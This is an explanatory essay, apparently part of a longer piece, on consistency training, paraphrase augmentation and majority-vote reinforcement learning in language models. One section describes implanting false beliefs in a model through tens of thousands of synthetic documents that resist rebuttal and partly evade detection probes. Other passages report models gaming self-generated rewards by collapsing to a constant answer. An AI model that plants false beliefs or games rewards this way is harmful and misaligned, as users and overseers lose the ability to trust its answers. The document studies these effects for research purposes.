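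About 461 of the 467 stable right answers stayed the same when the researchers removed the X-ray. That alone doesn't prove the model ignored the image, because a doctor's guess before seeing a scan may match their conclusion after seeing it. The researchers therefore also swapped in other patients' X-rays. Across the models they tested, answers that were stable and unaffected by removing the image stayed the same in 78–97% of these swaps. Most of these right answers therefore resemble those of the always-yes model, even though they look like a success for consistency training.

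The test is part of the problem. If a yes/no answer is wrong with the image and changes without it, the model must be right without it. Counting these cases shows that the original model was right on about 42% of the 861 questions with the X-ray and about 98% without it. Always saying yes would score only 81%, so the wording of the questions must nearly give away the answers. Depending on the image is therefore not good in itself. Of the original model's 492 answers that changed when the image was removed, only about six were right with it.

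Faulty image files may explain part of this. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan report 78.7% for the original model on a PadChest set of the same size, and describe a rescaling of the image files that the earlier paper doesn't mention. But bad files could not explain the 98%, because the model reached it with no image. The smaller set of 250 questions comes from the same collection, so the three-point gain in accuracy on it may also come partly from the wording.

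### Which layers to change

The researchers had chosen layers 15–19 after examining the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal signals into simpler components. One component in layer 17 had a value of 0 for the first pleural question and 268 for the second. When they subtracted the difference, the margin for the second question rose from −0.625 to 2.0, and the answer returned to yes. In *PSF-Med* (2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated this on 158 cases of flipped answers and fully reversed 23 of them.

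Yet adapting earlier layers made the margins most uniform across wordings. On 355 validation questions, the average difference in margin between wordings fell from 1.87 to 0.26 with adapters in layers 0–10, compared with 0.38 for layers 15–19 and 0.70 for layers 25–33. The researchers suggest that early changes stop the difference from developing, whereas later ones have to correct it. They don't report accuracy for this comparison, and a small difference doesn't imply accurate answers, since the always-yes model also had a difference close to zero.

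### What ties an answer to the X-ray

The consistency term only compares the model's answers to different wordings of a question about one X-ray, so it cannot make those answers depend on the patient. Only the label term does this, by penalising a model that gives the same answer for a patient with an effusion and a patient without one.

Sadanandan and Behzadan did not train a model on the label term alone, so it is unclear how much the consistency term added. In the BERT experiment, training on the label term alone produced most of the improvement. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing or Guessing?*, got good results in medical image models without directly penalizing differing answers. They trained on the correct answer to every rewording and added a term that makes the model's internal states more similar for rewordings of the same question and less similar for different questions.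 Accuracy on reworded yes/no questions about radiology images rose from 63.9% to 81.4%. Using only one of the two parts gave 65.0% or 74.6%, depending on the part. The added term discourages the model from having the same internal state for every question, but a model can often tell different questions apart by their text, so the term doesn't guarantee that the model uses the image either.

Training on labels doesn't guarantee that a model's answers depend on the image. If nearly every question about an enlarged heart in the training data has the answer yes, a model can lower its loss by learning to say yes without using the X-ray. *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (Wang, 2026) followed 2,000 questions through ordinary training on labelled medical images, without a consistency loss. The model gained 209 right answers and lost 187. Wang also counted the answers that were right with the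 correct image and wrong with a substitute. The model gained 155 of these and lost 203. Accuracy rose by about one point, if at all, while fewer of the right answers depended on having the correct image.

One remedy is to reward the model for changing its answer when the image changes. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, gave a model one point for a correct answer and half a point if its answer changed when they substituted a similar-looking image with a different label. On 400 questions, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. Cases where the model was wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14% to 6%. But the share of answers that stayed the same when the image was scrambled rose from 52% to 70%, the opposite of the intended effect. The training and test data also overlapped, so the measured gain in accuracy may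 be too high.

A model can become more stable without ignoring the image. *PSF-Med* switched off the layer-17 component for every question, without any training. Flips fell from 15.6% to 10.8%, and the share of answers that changed when the X-ray was swapped for another patient's rose slightly, from 30.8% to 32.4%. However, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%.

Even with labels, the results depend heavily on the training run. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* reports training with the combined loss on 2,000 examples. The main adapter cut flips on PadChest from 74% to 13% and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 91.4%, but accuracy on the Boston data fell from 84.7% to 80.6%. Across five runs that differed only in their random numbers, accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92%, so the best run was right and the worst run wrong on at least 40% of the questions.

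## Training on reworded documents and questions

Most of BERT's gain in consistent accuracy came from ordinary training on reworded text, known as paraphrase augmentation, and the consistency loss added only a little. The case for paraphrase augmentation is stronger than the case for a consistency loss. This training may change which facts a model can recall, as well as whether it gives the same answer twice. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with invented people.

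### A hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They chose these details independently at random, except for the place of work, which depended on the employer. Each person got a biography of six sentences, one per detail, and each sentence used one of about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for instance, was born in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta.

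In the first stage, called pretraining, the researchers trained a small GPT-2-type model from scratch on these biographies alone. In a shorter second stage, called fine-tuning, they trained it to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people. They then tested it on the other half, whose biographies were in the pretraining data but who were not the subject of any training question.

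| Biographies per person | Accuracy on the held-out half |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the biographies almost word for word, and it learned the answers for the first half of the people. It still failed on the other half. Most of its few right answers there were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Neither a model five times larger nor 1,350 passes through the text solved the problem.

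To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal signals. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe could not identify a person's employer until just before the text named it. Earlier in the biography, the probe was right about 2% of the time, little better than guessing. The model had apparently tied the employer to the details that came before it, as if it had learned that someone born on October 2, 1996 who went to MIT works for Meta. A question that gives only the person's name leaves out those earlier details. After training on five reworded and reordered biographies, the probe was right almost every time, even before the text had mentioned any of the six details. Probes given only the name had similar results, and their accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions.

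This result bears on neighbouring questions as well as on wording. A model that gives everyone the same birthplace has a consistency loss of zero, but it does badly at predicting the next word of 100,000 biographies with different birthplaces. A model that correctly answers 96.6% of questions about people it was never quizzed on must be using their names, so its right answers depend on the question, unlike those of the model that answers "Paris" whatever the country.

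The benefit also extends to facts that appear only once. When Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, so the model seems to have learned a general way of storing facts about people. Mixing questions into the pretraining text worked about as well, giving 86.6% accuracy with one biography each.

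The experiment used only one question wording for each detail, in both fine-tuning and the test, so it did not measure consistency across reworded questions. Judging by the probes, consistency would probably have been high.

"Accuracy" here also means only that an answer matched the biography. Nobody checked whether the biographies were possible, and one describes a person born in 2088 who had graduated from Oklahoma State University. The model would have learned the details just as well if they had all been true.

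### Real documents

Rewriting training data is now common for commercial models. *AFCS* (2026) lists several pretraining recipes that turn web pages into cleaner prose or questions and answers. The Chinese company Moonshot reworded factual text for its model Kimi K2 instead of repeating it, according to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), which credits the method with good results on SimpleQA.

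Researchers have tested the idea mainly through continued pretraining, which further trains an existing model to predict text from new documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that this works poorly when the new collection is small, and proposes first generating a larger collection from it. *SPA* (2026) reports that accuracy on questions about 200 short passages was 58.2% with five generated texts per passage and higher with 27.

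It is less clear that rewording itself helps. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 36 computer science papers, American court opinions and medical case reports, all too recent to be in the OLMo-2 models' original training data. They trained the models on these documents in different forms, keeping the total amount of text the same for each form. One form was the original, repeated. Another was the original plus nine paraphrases. A third replaced the original with a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers that another model had written from it.

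In the run closest to real pretraining, a model with 7 billion parameters started at 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents. Training on repeated copies of the original documents raised this to 37.2%. Adding paraphrases made almost no difference (37.5%), while the blog posts, textbook chapters and question sets raised the score to 42.3%. On questions that required combining several facts, the model started at 41.3% and scored 42.1%, 41.7% and 50.9% after the same three forms of training. These gains are far smaller than those in the biography experiment, but the documents were also much harder.

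Paraphrases did help when each training step contained less unrelated text. A model trained on the repeated original then got worse after about 20 exposures because it had begun to overfit to the exact wording, and paraphrases delayed this. More unrelated text also prevents overfitting, so paraphrases add little benefit when there is plenty of it. Lee and colleagues think this explains why Allen-Zhu and Li, who used small batches, found that rewording helped a lot, while Chang and colleagues (2024), who used large batches, found that it slightly hindered the learning of facts.

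The biography experiment fits this picture, since reordering sentences helped more than rewording them. Reordering changes the text before a fact, so the model can no longer rely on the usual context to predict it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports similar evidence. Models trained by repeating one sentence could recall the fact and answer paraphrased questions about it, but longer repetition did not consistently improve their ability to apply it or combine it with other facts. Training on varied prompts did help them use it. A model that is already competent may therefore need little help with wording, and varied training may mostly improve its answers to questions that go beyond the original sentence.

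Lee and colleagues also tested whether the rewriting model needs knowledge of the subject. They compared rewrites from eleven generator set-ups and found no sign that models with more knowledge wrote better training text. The model with the least measured knowledge of the documents' subjects produced the most effective rewrites. Rewriting therefore seems to work without adding knowledge from the rewriting model. This makes the method inexpensive, but it also gives no reason to expect the model to correct mistakes in the original.

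### Reworded questions

Developers can also fine-tune a finished model on reworded questions. Choi's RoParQ, mentioned earlier for its mixed results in mathematics, takes questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks and adds two rewordings of each, one by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Choi kept the 10,274 questions that Llama-3.1-8B reliably got right in only one or two of the three wordings, and used 70% of them for training. The training examples presumably include the benchmarks' correct answers, though Choi does not say so outright.

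Choi measures consistency by how much a model's accuracy on a question varies between wordings. On general knowledge, the average standard deviation fell from 0.22 to 0.16 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.16 to 0.14 for Mistral-7B and from 0.14 to 0.13 for Qwen3-4B. Their accuracy rose by 1.7, 3.8 and 1.9 points respectively. On mathematics, only Qwen3-4B improved in both consistency and accuracy.

These gains are hard to interpret. Only the fine-tuned models were prompted to paraphrase the question first, which may account for some of the difference. Choi also selected questions on which Llama was unstable, so almost any change to Llama would have made it look more stable on them. And a question that a model gets wrong in every wording has a standard deviation of zero, the same as one it always gets right.

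*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that do separate these cases. The researchers first trained a small model to write difficult rewordings. The model received no reward for a rewording if a judge model decided that the meaning had changed. Otherwise, the reward increased if the rewording differed from other rewordings and if it caused a question-answering model to err. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on such rewordings of questions from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. They paired each rewording with the data set's correct answer and used no consistency loss.

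For the test, they had four models write eight rewordings of each question and discarded those that changed the meaning. They reported how many questions Qwen3-8B answered correctly in all the remaining wordings and how many in at least one. This table uses the rewordings by DeepSeek-V3, and its other figures were calculated by subtraction. PopQA is another set of factual questions, not used in the training.

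| | SimpleQuestions, before | SimpleQuestions, after | PopQA, before | PopQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every wording | 5.7% | 18.3% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Right in some wordings | 36.3% | 17.6% | 20.4% | 13.9% |
| Right in no wording | 58.0% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy over all wordings | 21.6% | 26.3% | 15.9% | 17.9% |

On SimpleQuestions, consistent accuracy more than tripled. The share of questions that the model got right in only some wordings fell by 18.7 points, while the share right in every wording rose by 12.6 points and the share right in none rose by 6.1. The share right in none rose in all eight combinations of question set and rewriting model. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model became better at keeping to facts it could already recall. That seems correct for most of the questions that no longer had mixed results, but the model also lost some right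 answers that it used to give in at least one wording.

The model did better than it would have by only reinforcing its existing tendencies. On questions that it sometimes got right, it had been right in roughly 44% of wordings, so settling on right answers in that proportion would have moved about 8 points to the right answers instead of 12.6. Training on correct answers may explain the difference, and some of it may also come from the model learning what sort of answer the data set expects. The contribution of rewording is unknown because the researchers did not train a comparison model on the original wordings.

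Training on correct answers may not prevent movement towards error on the test questions, because those answers give the model facts only about the questions they belong to, and the test questions were different. The model could learn a general habit of giving one answer to a question regardless of phrasing, without learning which answer to the test questions is right.

### Implanting a false fact

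If varied documents can make a true fact easy to recall, they should also make a false one easy to recall. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false claims, usually training a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B for each. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Others ranged from plausible recent news to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

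For each claim, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it is true. A language model turned this description into 40,000 documents, including news stories, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because otherwise the trained model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. For comparison, they also put claims in the model's instructions and tried a method that directly edits the parameters linked to a fact.

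The first questions did not mention the claim. For the cake claim, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Except on the most absurd claims, the model trained on documents usually gave answers that fitted the falsehood. This goes well beyond stability under rewording, because the false temperature also affected answers to related questions.

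The researchers then tried to persuade the model that the claim was false. They told it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. The model mostly kept giving false answers, and in the debates it sometimes defended them with details from the documents. Qwen3-32B, trained the same way on six claims, gave false answers at about the same rate whether it reasoned briefly or for up to 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). By contrast, a model that only had the claim in its instructions often abandoned it when challenged, so training on the documents had changed more than what the model was willing to say.

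Variety mattered here much as it did in the experiments with true documents. Slocum and colleagues compared 40,000 paraphrases of the single description with 40,000 documents of many kinds. The two sets worked about equally well on direct questions about the claim, but the varied documents worked much better on indirect questions.

The lower the probability the original model gave a claim, the harder the claim was to implant. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods detected most of them but missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The scores may slightly overstate the method's success because the researchers discarded ambiguous replies. They tested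 only isolated facts, not whole systems of belief.

So earlier training partly protects a model against falsehoods that conflict with much of what it has learned, but protects it much less against a wrong date or birthplace, which conflicts with almost nothing else.

### Reliable and unreliable textbooks

Training on reworded text lets a model recall a fact from many different prompts, but whether the fact is true depends on the documents. The same holds for a student learning from a textbook. Suppose Ana learns chemistry from a book that specialists have checked line by line, while Ben learns from one whose author guessed half of the values. Both books correctly give the boiling point of ethanol as 78 °C. Ana and Ben study until they can answer any question about their books, however the teacher phrases it.

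Ana and Ben will both now say 78 °C however the question is worded, but only Ana's answer is modally safe. If the teacher had asked Ben about methanol instead, he might well have given one of the author's bad guesses just as readily. Further study would not help him, because it would only improve his recall of the book, including its errors. The boiling point of ethanol could hardly have been different, but modal safety also depends on the answers to similar questions, as with the broken calculator.

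By the same reasoning, a model that recalls what its documents state 96.6% of the time, as in the biography experiment, will be right roughly 96% of the time if the documents are accurate on about 99% of such facts. If the documents are accurate only half the time, the model will be right on about 48% of questions and repeat the documents' errors on another 48%. Rewording the questions would not separate the correct answers from the repeated errors, since the model recalls both equally well.

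Paraphrase augmentation is therefore enough for modal safety, across wordings and neighbouring questions, if the documents could not easily have been wrong about the fact or others like it, the rewriting preserves what they state, and the model reliably recalls facts of that kind. How the developers chose the documents also matters. If they have a policy of using well-checked sources, another training run would probably draw on sources just as good. If they happened to pick the one reliable source among many bad ones, the model is like Tom with his lucky thermometer.

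When five authors independently report the same birthplace, their agreement is a reason to believe it, because independent mistakes seldom match. But five rewrites of one article would agree even if the article were wrong. All 40,000 documents about cakes came from a single description, so their number is not evidence that the description is true.

People can sometimes tell that a textbook looks unreliable and discount what it says. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model does something similar by changing the people and institutions named in their documents. Belief in the false claims was about the same whether the names were well known, invented or absent. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. At least in this setting, the model did little to discount unreliable sources,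 so whoever assembled the documents had to judge their reliability. Testing how well they did so requires checking the model's answers on neighbouring facts against an independent source, because asking about the same fact in new words only tests recall.

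## Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer

Unlike training on reworded documents, training with a majority-vote reward requires only questions. This reward is used in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that highly rewarded outputs become more probable. The reward for a mathematics answer usually comes from an answer key, but a majority-vote reward comes from a vote among the model's own answers.

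Suppose a developer has a geometry problem but no solution to it. One step of training then goes like this:

1. The model attempts the problem several times, with random sampling on so that the attempts differ. Say four of eight attempts end in 12, three in 15 and one in 20.
2. The most frequent final answer, 12, becomes the self-label.
3. Each attempt that ended in 12 earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
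4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts like the rewarded ones become more probable.

When the model returns to this problem later, it votes again with its updated parameters. The winning answer doesn't need more than half the votes, and the procedure never checks whether it is correct. If the correct answer is 15, the three attempts that reached it receive no reward.

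### Large early gains

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called this method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the model trains on the test questions without their answers. They sampled 64 attempts per question for the vote and used 32 of them for the update. Their best-known result is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, or from about four of the 30 questions to twelve. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, though five other models gained between one and six points. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, so this model's votes contained little information about the correct answers.

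At the start, the majority vote was right on only 37% of the AIME questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to how widely the wrong answers varied. The most frequent answer accounted for only 16.6% of attempts, so even when the label was wrong, most wrong attempts didn't match it and correctly earned nothing. Most of the correct rewards are therefore zeros, which makes the 92% less reassuring. When the label is wrong, only wrong attempts earn a reward. Wrong answers can also vary this widely only when a question has many possible answers, and on a yes/no question a wrong label makes every reward wrong.

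*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward, under the name self-rewarded training, on larger sets of problems and tested the model on problems outside them. Accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level. For two of the three training sets, the model did about as well as when it was trained with the correct answers.

The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 competition problems. Accuracy rose for the first 400 to 600 updates and then fell, while the share of attempts earning the reward jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the final answer "1". A constant answer earns the maximum reward, just as it brought BERT's consistency loss to zero.

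### One question with two possible answers

The effect on a single right answer is easiest to see with one question, two possible answers and three attempts per vote. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) solves this case exactly.

Let $p$ be the current probability that an attempt is right. Training changes the log-odds of the right answer, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when $p$ is 50% and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 100%. As $z$ rises, $\ln p$ increases at a rate of $1-p$ and $\ln(1-p)$ decreases at a rate of $p$. The simplest training rule therefore raises $z$ by $1-p$ for each right attempt that earns the reward, lowers it by $p$ for each wrong attempt that earns it, and averages these changes over the three attempts.

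| Right attempts | Probability | Attempts that earn the reward | Push on the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $p^3$ | All three | $1-p$ |
| 2 | $3p^2(1-p)$ | The two right ones | $\tfrac{2}{3}(1-p)$ |
| 1 | $3p(1-p)^2$ | The two wrong ones | $-\tfrac{2}{3}p$ |
| 0 | $(1-p)^3$ | All three | $-p$ |

The average push is the sum of each probability times its push. The two middle rows contribute $2p^2(1-p)^2$ and $-2p^2(1-p)^2$, which cancel. The other two rows leave

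$$p^3(1-p) - p(1-p)^3 = p(1-p)\big[p^2-(1-p)^2\big] = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

The factor $2p-1$ sets the direction of the push. It is positive when the model is right more than half the time and negative when it is right less than half the time. The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the push as the model settles on either answer. At 50% the average push is zero, but any small departure grows. Ding shows that GRPO, the training algorithm Zuo and colleagues used, gives the same formula multiplied by a constant when the model makes three attempts. Voting over more attempts changes the size of the push but not its direction.

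Now take two questions, one that the model gets right in 55% of attempts and one that it gets right in 45%. Suppose a round of training consists of enough small updates to move the log-odds by ten times the average push, for example 100 updates with a step size of 0.1. For the first question the push is 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.10, or about 0.025. One round moves its log-odds from 0.20 to 0.45, which corresponds to a probability of 61%. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

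| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, question starting at 55% | 55% | 61% | 73% | 87% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| Right, question starting at 45% | 45% | 39% | 27% | 13% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| Chance that two attempts agree, either question | 51% | 52% | 60% | 77% | 88% | 93% | 97% |

With further rounds, the model gets arbitrarily close to answering the first question correctly every time and the second incorrectly every time. Agreement between attempts rises equally on both questions, but average accuracy across the two stays at 50% in every round.

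### Whether the stable right answer was lucky

Before training, a right answer to the 55% question was lucky, since 45 of every 100 attempts at the same prompt would have been wrong. After ten rounds of training, only about one in 100 would be wrong, so getting the right answer no longer takes luck.

Luck during training may still affect which answer the model ends on. The table follows the average push, but actual votes vary. When the probability of the right answer is 55%, a majority vote among three attempts picks the wrong answer 43% of the time. A series of wrong votes can take the probability below 50%, where the average push favours the wrong answer. By a rough calculation, the question that starts at 55% would end on the wrong answer in about one training run in five with a step size of 0.1, and in fewer than one in 200 with a step size of 0.01. The question that starts at 45% would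 end on the right answer at the same rates.

Larger votes also reduce this kind of luck. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why a vote can be wrong. The winning answer may not be the model's most probable one, or the most probable answer may itself be wrong. More attempts help only with the first problem. On the 55% question, a vote among 64 attempts is right about 79% of the time, and it takes more than 500 attempts to reach 99%. On the 45% question, votes of those sizes are wrong about 79% and 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that, without outside supervision, one generally cannot tell from the votes that the most probable answer is wrong.

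So careful training can ensure that nearly every run would settle on the same answer to a question, but it doesn't protect against errors on similar questions. The same procedure made the model right about the first question and wrong about the second, where the right answer had started only ten points lower. Whether the right answer is modally safe depends on how often the model initially favours the right answer on questions of that kind. If it starts above 50% on 95 of 100 similar questions, training will make it reliably right on about 95 of them, and its success on any one of them is not much of an accident. If it starts above 50% on only half of them, training will make it reliably right on about half and reliably wrong on the rest, so its success on any one of them is largely luck.

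If the model gave the correct answer 55% of the time before training, its stable answer afterwards still seems lucky, much as in the coin toss. Unless the model's probabilities avoid the range just below 50% for some reason, it should start at 45% on about as many questions as at 55%, so such a slight lean is hardly evidence of being right. A start of 95% is much better evidence, because a reasonably competent model should start at 95% far more often than at 5%.

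### Sharpening in language models

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a more general version of the single-question result, for any number of possible answers. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best response to a majority-vote reward is to multiply the odds of the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Each real update makes part of this change, and repeated updates move the model towards always giving the initial majority answer, which they call sharpening. The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same and that every update makes it more probable, so it describes where training leads once the majority answer has stopped changing.

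Their experiments suggest that the vote usually settles early. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a related reward based on the model's confidence instead of a vote. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer that the model already preferred. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems during training with the majority vote itself as the reward. Across three models and two benchmarks, 44.5% of problems were solved at the start and stayed solved, 0.7% went from unsolved to solved, and the models got worse on 21.6%. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of problems, while the stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%.

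Llama's overall accuracy on MATH-500 nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If these figures describe the same point in training, "got worse" must include many partial declines, because accuracy could be at most 46.2% if all of the 53.8% had become wholly wrong. Still, Lin and colleagues found something close to the 45% example. The right answer appeared in 41.1% of Llama's attempts while its votes were still changing from one update to the next, but in 3.3% once the votes stopped changing. Problems that had got worse rarely recovered. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) likewise describes this lock-in as a race between the leading answers.

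Zuo and colleagues found that single answers after training were more accurate than the original model's majority votes. The single-question picture does not account for this, because it implies that training can at most make the model always give its original majority answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) reports that at practical batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest comes from training on other questions. Training on a question can therefore raise accuracy on others even when its self-label is wrong, but it can also do harm.

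### How many questions end with one answer

Whether a model collapses to giving the same answer to every question depends on how many questions it trains on. In experiments by He and colleagues, the same small Qwen model was trained on random subsets of DAPO, from 32 problems to 16,384, for 600 updates each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems. With 512 or more, the model's agreement with itself kept rising, but its rewards stopped matching whether its answers were correct. When the runs for 32, 128 and 512 problems were repeated with three random seeds, the model collapsed in every run with 512 problems and in none with 32.

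A model can become stable while giving wrong answers. Another run used 32 problems on which nearly all of the model's initial votes were wrong. After 100 updates, the winning answer was wrong on every problem, and the model increasingly agreed with itself on all of them. It did not collapse, and its accuracy on other tests improved.

The method works on 128 problems but fails on 512, even though more training data usually makes a model more robust. Ding attributes this to parameters shared across questions. Some of a model's parameters affect only a few questions, while others, such as those that set a general preference for "yes" or for small numbers, affect all of them.

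Suppose a model answers many yes/no questions, saying yes 62% of the time on half of them and 38% on the others. In the push formula, let $p$ now stand for the probability of "yes". The pushes on the two groups are 0.057 towards yes and 0.057 towards no, so they cancel in any parameter that the questions share. Suppose chance variation in the votes then shifts the model slightly towards yes on every question, to 64% and 40%. The pushes become 0.065 towards yes and 0.048 towards no. They no longer cancel, so the shared preference for yes grows, which unbalances the pushes further.

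This feedback operates while the model is undecided, with probabilities between about 21% and 79%. Outside that range, the push weakens as the model becomes surer, and a shared nudge dies away. Ordinary sharpening moves each question out of the undecided range, so there is a race between sharpening and the shared preference. With $N$ questions, each gets only one $N$th of the training, so sharpening takes $N$ times as long. Every question moves the shared preference, so its growth rate doesn't fall as $N$ rises. Adding questions therefore gives the shared preference more time to take over. It wins above a critical number of questions, roughly

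$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F_{\max}/F_{\text{start}})}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the initial chance imbalance and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect on each question. $F_{\text{start}}$ is the push at the model's starting confidence, and $F_{\max}$ is the largest possible push, about 0.096, which occurs at 79% confidence. The critical number is small when the shared parameter has a strong effect and when the model starts out unsure. Doubling $\lambda$ divides it by about four. The initial imbalance matters much less, because it enters the formula only through a logarithm.

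In Ding's simulations, the numerator was about 2.6. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and every question starting at 62% or 38%, the formula gives a critical number of about 500, and the simulated value was 536. If the questions started at 55% or 45% instead, the formula would give about 190. The model's initial majority answer was right on 80% of the simulated questions. In runs that collapsed, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward rose to 0.999.

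The figure of 536 is close to He and colleagues' 512 only by coincidence, since nobody has measured $\lambda$ for their model. But the explanation fits their design. Every run had 600 updates of 32 problems each. Each problem therefore came up 600 times in the smallest set but only about 37 times in the set of 512, so problems in the larger set stayed undecided for much longer.

Ding did not test a pretrained language model, and the closest test used a small network that learned to compare the sums of two groups of three digits. When Ding built the network so that no parameter could push all its answers the same way, it never collapsed. It collapsed again when such a parameter was added back. However, predictions of collapse based on a network's untrained state were poor. One network predicted to be stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also tried rewarding the network for answering yes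 and no equally often overall. This stopped it from always giving the same answer, but it settled on another rule unrelated to the sums, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also derives collapse from majority voting and shared parameters, but concludes that collapse is inevitable. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the stable runs on 32 and 128 problems, unless those runs would have collapsed with longer training.

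In the simulations, runs near the critical number had different outcomes even when only their random numbers differed. With 584 questions, some runs collapsed and others did not, depending on the first 100 or so passes through the data. A right answer from a run that avoided collapse is stable, but another run could easily have replaced it with whatever single answer took over.

### Checking the votes with a tool

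Several remedies still base the reward on the model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues took self-labels from the original model and kept them fixed. This made training much more stable, presumably because the labels differ between questions and a constant answer no longer matches them, but it leaves wrong labels uncorrected. They also trained only on the one-third of DAPO problems with the highest initial agreement, which prevented collapse for three passes through the data. *Self-Harmony* (2025) has the model reword each question and favours answers that are common under both wordings. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on MATH-500 from 42.7% to 69.6%, compared with 71.8% when it was trained on the correct answers. The method helps with errors that depend on wording, but it still favours a wrong answer that is common under both wordings.

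*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside check to the vote. After the model attempts a problem, a second language model, the verifier, turns the working of each attempt into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the program's output matches the attempt's final answer, that attempt counts as more than one vote (five in the most successful setting). The answer with the most votes becomes the label, and training continues as in TTRL.

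On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.7% before training, 15.8% after TTRL and 20.8% after training with the checked vote. The 5-point gap between the two methods is only about one and a half questions out of 30, averaged over 16 evaluations. But the checked vote did better than TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark that Liao and colleagues tried. The improvement was smaller on the easier MATH-500, between 1.1 and 2.2 points.

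The program accounts for about half of the five-point gain on AIME. With the same verifier but no program, the score was 18.3%. When the trained model acted as its own verifier, it reached only 16.7%, although self-checking worked nearly as well as the outside verifier for two other models. Accuracy fell when the trained model could use the tool in its own attempts but was still rewarded for agreeing with an ordinary vote.

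The contrast is clearer on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The verifier translated each proposed solution into logical constraints, which a solver program checked. The model initially scored 52.1%. TTRL reduced this to 48.6%, while the checked vote raised it to 78.5%.

The checks were often wrong. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the verifier's verdict was correct on 73.2% of attempts. Only about 21% of all attempts were right, so rejecting every attempt would have been more accurate. The verifier was still useful because it passed 51.5% of right attempts and only about 21% of wrong ones, a figure calculated from the published results. With five votes for an attempt that passes and one for an attempt that fails, a right attempt gets about 3.1 votes on average and a wrong one about 1.8.

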